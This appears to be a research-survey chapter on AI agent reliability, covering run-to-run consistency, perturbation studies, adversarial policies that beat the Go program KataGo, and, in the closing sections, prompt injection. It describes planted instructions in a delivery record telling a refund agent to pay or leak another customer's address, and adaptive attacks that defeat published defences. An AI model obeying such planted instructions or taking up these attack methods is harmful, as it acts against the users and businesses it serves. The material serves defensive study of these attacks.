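Some apparent sensitivity to wording is random variation that would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow, a business software company, measured this variation in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* by sending 11 models the same prompt twice. The tasks were summarising support cases and chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from requests. Each task used a single call to a model, with no agent choosing actions over several steps.

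For each pair of replies, GPT-4.1 judged whether the content differed. If it did, the researchers checked whether any measure of quality had changed, for better or worse. Their score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \Delta_{\text{content}} \times \Delta_{\text{quality}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is the share of pairs whose content differed, and $\Delta_{\text{quality}}$ is the share of those pairs whose quality also changed. If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content and 15 of those 50 differ in quality, the score is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.85$, or 85 out of 100.

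Identical prompts scored 94.3 out of 100 on average, so 5.7 points were lost without any change to the prompt. Small edits to spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing lowered the score to 85.5, but more than a third of that 14.5-point loss probably had nothing to do with the edits. Asking for a particular output format gave 84.0, translating the prompt gave 79.2, and reordering its parts gave 76.3. The score falls when results improve as well as when they get worse, so it measures consistency, not loss of quality.

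Larger models were not always more robust. Ministral 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.4 overall, ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model at 87.3. Llama 3.1 8B, also with 8 billion parameters, came last at 69.5. Even Ministral's score fell to 58.0 when it had to write YAML, a common format for structured data.

Engineers can reduce random variation by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next token. Some variation remains, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the computing itself. Servers process requests in groups whose size depends on demand, and this can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and an agent may then take a different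 action.

Repetition makes modest unreliability much more visible. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of five successes in a row is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 99.999%. A developer who keeps the best of five attempts will almost never see the agent fail, but a shop that needs all five to succeed will see at least one failure 41% of the time. A different agent could have the same 90% average because it always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. That agent would succeed five times in a row on 90% of tasks, so the shop can't tell from the average alone how often it will get five successes.

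### Two years of progress in accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues designed a measure of outcome consistency to tell these two kinds of agent apart. They ran 15 models five times on every task and recorded the share of successful runs, $\hat p_t$, for each task $t$. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that maximum, subtracting from one and averaging over all $T$ tasks gives

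$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{0.25}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the study estimated the variance differently and gave every task with mixed results a zero, so its consistency figures can't be compared with the corrected ones.

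Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency of 0.80, because it usually failed the same tasks every time. High consistency is therefore desirable only if accuracy is high too. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and do not always use the same one.

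Prompt robustness compares accuracy on paraphrased instructions with accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

A language model wrote five paraphrases of every instruction, imitating the way people type, with abbreviations, missing words and small errors. An agent that completes 80% of tasks as first worded and 68% after rewording scores 0.85, the ratio of the two rates. Because the score compares averages, it misses changes that cancel out, a weakness that Faghih and colleagues identified. An agent gets a perfect 1 even if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had completed and complete ten others it had failed.

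The researchers used the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to the 26 whose answer keys had no known errors, and GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They combined consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the latest in May 2026, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

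The agents handled faulty tools better than reworded instructions. The researchers made tools time out, return errors or send incomplete data, and compared accuracy with and without these faults, as they did for paraphrases. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, fault robustness averages 0.97 and prompt robustness 0.86. Robustness to changes in the format of data and tools, such as new date formats and renamed fields, averages 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems more serious than a casually typed request.

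The comparison is less even than it looks. The test software started a fault on 20% of tool calls, but according to its published outline it then retried the call up to three times itself, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that reached the agent as failures was therefore only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.021$$

An agent that makes ten tool calls has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one failure, whereas paraphrasing altered the instruction in every task. The results show that occasional tool faults did little damage, but agents might not cope as well if faults were as common as rewordings.

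### Changes to the tools and formats an agent must use

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse pattern. The team tested GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2, each with a different scaffold, on programming, data-processing and tool-calling tasks. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of runs that agreed on pass or fail. It stayed between 0.75 and 0.90 when they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or inserted irrelevant text, but changes to the environment did far more harm.

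In one test, the researchers moved the description of a software bug from the prompt to a simulated issue tracker, so the agent had to fetch it with a tool. Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 25.3%. It used much the same mix of tools as before but in a different order. In another test, the agent had to write its tool calls in XML instead of JSON, two standard formats for structured data, and Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1%. It chose suitable functions, and the same calls worked in JSON, but in XML it left out brackets and wrote mismatched tags, so the software could not read the calls.

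The two teams changed the environment in different ways, which may explain why they disagree. In the Princeton tests, an agent mainly had to read familiar information in a new arrangement and use slightly different names, which the test software translated back. Raj and colleagues changed where the agent had to look for information and which syntax it had to produce. A shop's refund agent might therefore cope easily with a reordered customer record but stop working when the payment service requires a new message format. A few test calls in the new format would reveal the second problem before it affected customers.

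### Missing, superfluous and false information

The changes described so far mostly left the agent with everything it needed. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when some information is missing or wrong. The study changed one of four things the agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools.

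The researchers changed each of the four in three ways, by removing something needed, adding plausible but irrelevant material, or replacing something correct with an error. This gave 12 combinations. A language model wrote the edits, and a second one checked that each edit affected only one of the four, kept the same goal and left some way to reach the right result. When information was missing, the agent could sometimes find it elsewhere or ask a simulated user, who would supply it.

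Xu and colleagues ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. Each model did each task once without changes and once with each of the 12 changes. APEX-Agents tests professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several software applications, and scores each as a success or failure. The losses below are relative, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25%.

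| Model | APEX-Agents: clean | Perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon: clean | Perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
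| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The bottom row gives the fall in the average score. Averaging the ten models' individual losses on Toolathlon gives a higher figure, about 30%, because the models with the lowest clean scores tended to lose the largest share of their score.

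Clean performance did not predict these losses well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and the largest relative loss. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend could be due to chance. DeepSeek's Pro and Flash models differ by one point on a general capability index, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. The models' robustness ranking also changed almost completely between the two benchmarks, so robustness in one kind of work may be a poor predictor of robustness in another.

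### A false tool description

Some of the smallest edits lowered success rates the most. Xu and colleagues compared 67 changes to tools for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered the model's success rate by about 5 percentage points, while rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21.1. One new description falsely stated that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file.

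The likely reason is that a false description doesn't cause an error message. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error and can look for another way, but an agent wrongly told that it cannot open a file may never try. An outdated description of a shop's refund function could likewise do more harm than an outage of the function.

The evidence for this ranking is weak, though. The researchers tested 19 rewritten descriptions, so a fall of 21.1 points is a net loss of four successes. Removing a tool, also tested 19 times, led to one fewer success. The groups also contained different tasks, so a few unusual cases could account for the difference.

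The changes also made some successful runs use more tokens. For Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs used 73% more tokens on average than on the clean tasks, although the median hardly changed. A few runs in which the agent got stuck in loops caused most of the increase. An operator who counted only successes would miss it.

### Why these losses are larger than Princeton's

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from the severity of the changes. Paraphrasing an instruction keeps its information, but eight of the 12 combinations in AgentPerturb remove something or make it false. Xu and colleagues prompted the model writing the edits to produce versions that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would question. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination.

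Severity does not fully explain which changes do the most harm. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, superfluous information was the most harmful of the three kinds of change on APEX-Agents, even though it left every true fact in place. These additions could be long, such as 300 words of background about other work. APEX-Agents has no conversation history, so the researchers had a model invent one before editing it, and some of the loss may come from the extra text itself. That would fit the finding by Hashemi Rad and colleagues that even a harmless earlier exchange made agents fail more often under attack. The two studies also used different tasks, models and scaffolds, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed.

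The figures for individual models are rough. GLM-5.2's clean score of 16% on Toolathlon is four tasks out of 25. Its relative loss was 55.6%, but it would have been 41% if the model had completed three clean tasks and 65% if it had completed five. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so these losses mix the effect of the change with ordinary variation between runs. The full benchmark has 79 tasks, and the researchers used the 25 for which they could finish all the runs within their computing budget. They tested all the agents with one scaffold and never combined two changes, although changes often occur together in real work.

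Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after succeeding on the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never suspected in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. The most common first mistake, made in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later work.

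These 30 runs help show what an unnoticed mistake looks like, but they cannot show how often agents notice altered information, because the researchers did not examine the runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded. Some of the failures might also have happened without any change. Only ten of the 30 came from APEX-Agents, and they can explain only a few points of the model's fall from 88 to 47 there.

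### How one misreading spreads

One APEX-Agents case shows how a small omission can lead to a confident wrong answer. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct method takes the ratio of value to earnings at which the buyer trades (17.1), subtracts the ratio it pays for the target (4.5), and multiplies the difference by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million.

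Xu and colleagues deleted the buyer's ratio, 17.1, from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in slides the agent could read. The agent searched the slides only for the earnings figure, because that was the figure its procedure mentioned. The request referred to the buyer's ratio, but the agent dismissed this as irrelevant. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the target's price, not the value added.

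After the agent misread the task, each later step was consistent with the one before. Its search returned the number it was looking for, the multiplication was correct, and no tool reported an error. A conventional program might have stopped because a value was missing, but the agent found a different calculation that didn't need it.

A misreading can do more harm when an agent has more freedom to act. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that an airline agent, as in τ-bench, has few valid actions, so a slightly wrong interpretation often leads to the same booking change. An agent searching the web, as in GAIA, may follow a different line of enquiry from its first query, and each page it reads can take it further from the question.

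The length of a task matters as well. In the simplest model, an agent completes each step correctly with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The probability of completing all $n$ steps is then $p^n$. For 50 steps, this gives

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Over a long task, a difference of one percentage point in the success rate per step can determine whether an agent usually finishes, but it is hard to notice in a short test. Going from 99% to 98% doubles the error rate, which lowers the chance of finishing about as much as doubling the number of steps would.

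Independence is a poor assumption, however, because agents can correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but notices and repairs a share $r$ of them before they do any harm. Its chance of finishing becomes

$$\big(1 - 0.02\,(1-r)\big)^{50}$$

With no repairs, this is 36%. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, the figure is 61%, the same as for an agent that makes half as many. If it repairs nine in ten, the figure is about 90%. Improving an agent's ability to check its own work can therefore help as much as reducing the number of mistakes it makes.

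Mistakes also tend to come in groups. At 2% per step, an agent averages one mistake in 50 steps. If each original misreading causes five wrong steps, the same average means that at most one run in five contains a misreading, so at least 80% of runs have no mistakes, compared with the 36% that the simple formula predicts. When mistakes cluster, the formula therefore underestimates how many runs succeed, but the runs that go wrong are harder to repair, because the agent has several wrong results that appear to support one another.

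Not every departure from the usual path matters. Raj and colleagues compared the order of actions in different runs. On programming tasks, most of the variation came early, when an agent might reasonably explore a problem in several ways. On the data-processing tasks, Kimi-K2's runs also diverged late, while it was combining its results and had less opportunity to correct itself.

An agent is probably more likely to recover if it gets a sign that something is wrong. In another case that Xu and colleagues describe, the notes named a folder and a search function that did not exist. The agent's first calls failed, so it tried other formats until one worked at step 6, four steps later than in the clean run. It still gave a wrong answer because of a separate change in the notes, which produced no error message.

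## Opponents that learn an agent's weaknesses, as shown in Go

An opponent can watch an agent, find out what makes it fail, and practise until it can reliably cause that failure, whereas a false tool description stays the same however the agent reacts. The most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained programs to beat one particular agent.

### Exploitability

An agent's exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by training against that agent, compared with what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Let $u(\pi', \pi)$ be the average payoff to an opponent $\pi'$ who plays against agent $\pi$, and $v^*$ the opponent's payoff under perfect play. Then

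$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, two perfect players each average 0. Suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, averaging 0.1 points per round, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

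Nobody can calculate an agent's exploitability exactly in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers can only train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, and see how well it does. This gives a lower bound, since a better opponent might gain more. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives 0.5. An adversary that wins 97% of its games therefore shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

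In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The adversaries won, but perhaps only because the robots were less capable than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

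### How the adversary beat KataGo

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and these suggestions and estimates guide a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned mainly from games against itself.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from their losses. The adversary had no access to the network's weights, but it could run the network on any position, and its search used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

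The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness, involving what they call cyclic groups.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The adversary places a few stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it usually doesn't do so in time and loses the whole ring. KataGo typically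 estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human beginners, whom KataGo would beat, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

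People can copy this strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how much search the defender used and the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

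| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
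| Same | Large cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | just under 5% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | just under 5% |
| Transformer network | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new ones still won. The "gift" attack induced KataGo to give away two stones unnecessarily, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then prevented it from taking a stone back. This attack did not use a ring.

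When the developers added positions from these new attacks, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the new cyclic attack's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 75% of games at the same 4,096 visits.

The second defence was a form of adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the undefended program won 66% of games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

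For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer version reached roughly the level of the best humans, but it lost 78% of games to a new cyclic adversary, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, mainly because the transformer had trained far less than KataGo.

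Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixed the two designs. They had the original adversary play 720 games from positions with rings already on the board. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, the test that earlier defences in Go failed.

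The KataGo project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them in its main training run in August. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, but its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. These ratings measure how well the new networks play ordinary Go, not whether a newly trained adversary could beat them.

### How far the argument goes

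Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should have been easy to achieve in Go. The program played far better than people, the rules allowed an attacker only a few kinds of action, and the defenders knew about the weakness. New attacks still worked, so the researchers expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks.

KataGo is clearly strong at ordinary Go. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, this put Shin 18.5 points ahead before the first move, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Greater skill doesn't seem to make a Go program more robust. As the transformer network trained, it became better at Go but more vulnerable to the original adversary.

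The narrow rules helped the attacker as well as the defender. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, and the adversary could practise as often as it liked against an unchanging copy of its target. A fraudster who writes to a shop's refund agent gets far fewer attempts, and the shop may notice and block the account. Failure in Go doesn't prove that every other agent is easier to break. But an attacker may not need much access to the target. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never trained against. Pelrine also beat two of the defended programs, the transformer and this version of KataGo, without a computer's help. Against the latter, Pelrine copied the larger ring from the May 2024 attack and won at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

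The defenders knew about the weakness but trained against it only lightly. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from attack positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. In the nine-round experiment, the defender's extra training made up about 1% of its total computation. These results don't show whether much more training would work. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

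The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Searches that need less computing might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an adversary.

The best-supported part of the argument is that KataGo fails to generalise. Nearly all the successful attacks used rings, and a person who knows how to answer one of these attacks can answer the rest by capturing the stones inside the ring. After training on many examples, KataGo could handle those but not slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never see some kinds of position. They suggest training against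 a varied population of opponents, or with methods designed to approach unexploitable play.

Such methods may be harder to apply outside two-player games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL, a defence based on game theory, works against its attack when a single defender with prior knowledge faces a single attacker with directly opposed goals. The attack is designed for settings with several parties, where those conditions often don't hold.

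### Did the defences make attacks more expensive?

A defence that makes attacks harder can be useful without being perfect, which is the best reply to this pessimistic reading. The table partly supports this. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained adversary won only 4% against the nine-round defender. The separately trained adversary still won 81% against that defender at 512 visits, but by then it had also stopped improving with training.

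More search helps KataGo even without special training. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries trained against KataGo with more search set deeper traps. KataGo still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits in five other positions, taken from games it had lost with 1 million.

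Adapting an old attack also took much less compute than the figures in the table, which include the training of the earlier adversaries from which the new ones started. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 GPU-days of further training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train KataGo itself.

These percentages can overstate the computing used for defence, because most of KataGo's computing went into learning to play Go. The nine-round defender's extra training took 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of the 1,401 used to train the separate adversary. But the defender needed attacks to train on, and including the first eight rounds of those attacks brings the total for defence to about 4,400 GPU-days. Which side needed less computing therefore depends on whether the defender has to find the attacks itself. A defender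 that has to find them alone is at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs only one that works.

### Three standards of robustness

Go has no obvious equivalent of the small pixel changes used to define robustness for image classifiers, so Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that could also apply to other agents.

Under the first standard, human robustness, an agent must not make serious mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game may hand some of the agent's decisions to such a person. The agent fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result without hindsight. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, since even an amateur could avoid the fatal mistakes almost every time. For the refund agent, the observer might call in a clerk when a customer claims that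 another employee has approved the payment. If an ordinary clerk would check the records and refuse, an agent that pays has failed. Accepting a forged receipt is more excusable under this standard if the receipt would also fool the clerk.

The second standard, training-compute robustness, is the smallest amount of computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least a chosen share of games while using no more computing per move than the agent. Researchers can only find upper limits for it. A successful attack shows that the amount needed is no more than the attacker used, but a failed attack doesn't show that more is needed, because another method might have worked. For a 50% win rate, one upper limit is the computing needed to train an equal copy of the agent, since the copy would win half its games against the original.

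The cost of attacking a refund agent would include messages, accounts and the attacker's time as well as computing. The shop could compare this cost with what the attacker stands to gain. An attack that takes 1,401 GPU-days to find is not worthwhile for a single $500 refund, but might pay if the attacker can reuse it at thousands of shops that run the same model.

Inference-compute robustness, the third standard, measures how quickly an agent overcomes an attack as its computing time increases. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the agent improves against a copy of itself whose computing time stays fixed. The defended programs did badly on this standard against the strongest adversaries, which took more search to beat than such a copy did. They did much better against the gift attack and the separately trained cyclic attack, though both exploited mistakes that people would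 avoid. An agent can therefore look robust on this standard until someone finds a stronger attack.

A shop could test its refund agent the same way, by giving it more time to reread the policy and check the records, and measuring how much the rate of wrongful refunds falls. Extra checking does not always help much, as Hashemi Rad and colleagues found when they added a second model to check an agent's actions.

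## Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

An opponent has to play a whole game against KataGo to beat it, but someone attacking an agent that reads email, web pages or business records may only need to leave text where the agent will read it. Suppose the refund agent looks up a delivery record with a comment box. An outsider could use it to tell the agent to pay a refund or to include another customer's address in its reply. This is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent acts as though the instruction came from the shop or the customer.

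### One stream of text

A language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens. For the refund agent, that sequence contains the shop's policy, the customer's messages and the delivery record. The scaffold inserts markers that show where each part begins and where it came from, and developers train models to follow instructions in some parts and treat the others only as information. But the markers are tokens too, and models learn to distinguish the parts through training, which doesn't always work. Language models lack the separate channels for commands and data that conventional database software can use. With separate channels, if a customer types a command into the "name" box, the software treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

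The agent can't ignore everything it retrieves, because it needs that information to do its job. It should take into account a statement in the record that the customer refused the parcel, but it should not obey an instruction there to approve a refund. A comment that a manager has already approved the refund is harder to handle, because a real manager or a fraudster could have written it. Both could use exactly the same words, so the agent can't tell who wrote the comment by reading it more carefully and has to know who can write in the comment field.

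A prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who the attacker is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user's attempt to make a model act against its developer's intentions, usually to obtain harmful material. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to make the agent act against the user's intentions, for example by sending out private data or deleting files. The refund agent can face a mix of the two, such as when a customer hides an instruction in a receipt and uploads it.

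A model that resists prompt injections may still comply with a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. When the request itself was malicious, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model in the comparison.

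### Attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is with static attacks, which are written in advance and do not change in response to the target. They take little effort to run and allow a fair comparison between models. But a defence can block every attack in a collection and still let through a new variation. An adaptive attacker looks for such a variation by studying the defence or by revising the attack after seeing how the target responds.

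Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

All the attack methods followed the same cycle of trying an attack, observing the result and using it to choose the next one. Some used gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. Others used a language model that learned from its successes, or a search that repeatedly altered the most promising candidates. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked every success by hand to rule out scoring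 errors.

Two of the defences rely only on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special tokens and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. In one example, the planted text presented the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of that task is little help.

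These figures show that a low success rate for static attacks is very weak evidence of security. They don't prove that every possible defence will fail, and they don't show which of the 12 is best, because each defence had its own benchmark.

Researchers often use static attacks because good adaptive ones take a lot of effort to develop. A simple program can find attacks on image classifiers far more effectively than a person can. But automatic methods for attacking language models have so far been slow and needed careful adjustment, and Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still routinely outperform them.

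### How much effort to allow the attacker

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, with no fixed limit. An obvious objection is that no real attacker has such resources. One well-known automatic method takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens, and a shop would notice that many strange messages long before the attacker finished.

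The researchers reply that they were testing whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can manage, as in cryptography. But they don't think a defence is secure in this sense if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of graphics processors.

The attacker also doesn't have to use the shop to find an attack that works. Anyone with access to the same model, or a similar one, can practise on it and then send the shop a single message. Such attacks often carry over from one model to another, as they did in Go. The human competitors broke every scenario they were tested in without a huge computing budget.

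Assuming a very powerful attacker is therefore reasonable when a researcher claims that a defence stops prompt injection. The assumption is less useful to a shop that wants to compare what an attack would cost with what it could earn, because Nasr and colleagues did not look for the cheapest successful attack.

### Success rates for recent models

Developers differ greatly in how much they publish about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported tests for four types of agent work (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI reported a single score, for known attacks on GPT-5.5's connections to outside services, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Only Anthropic showed how an attacker's chance of success grew with repeated attempts.

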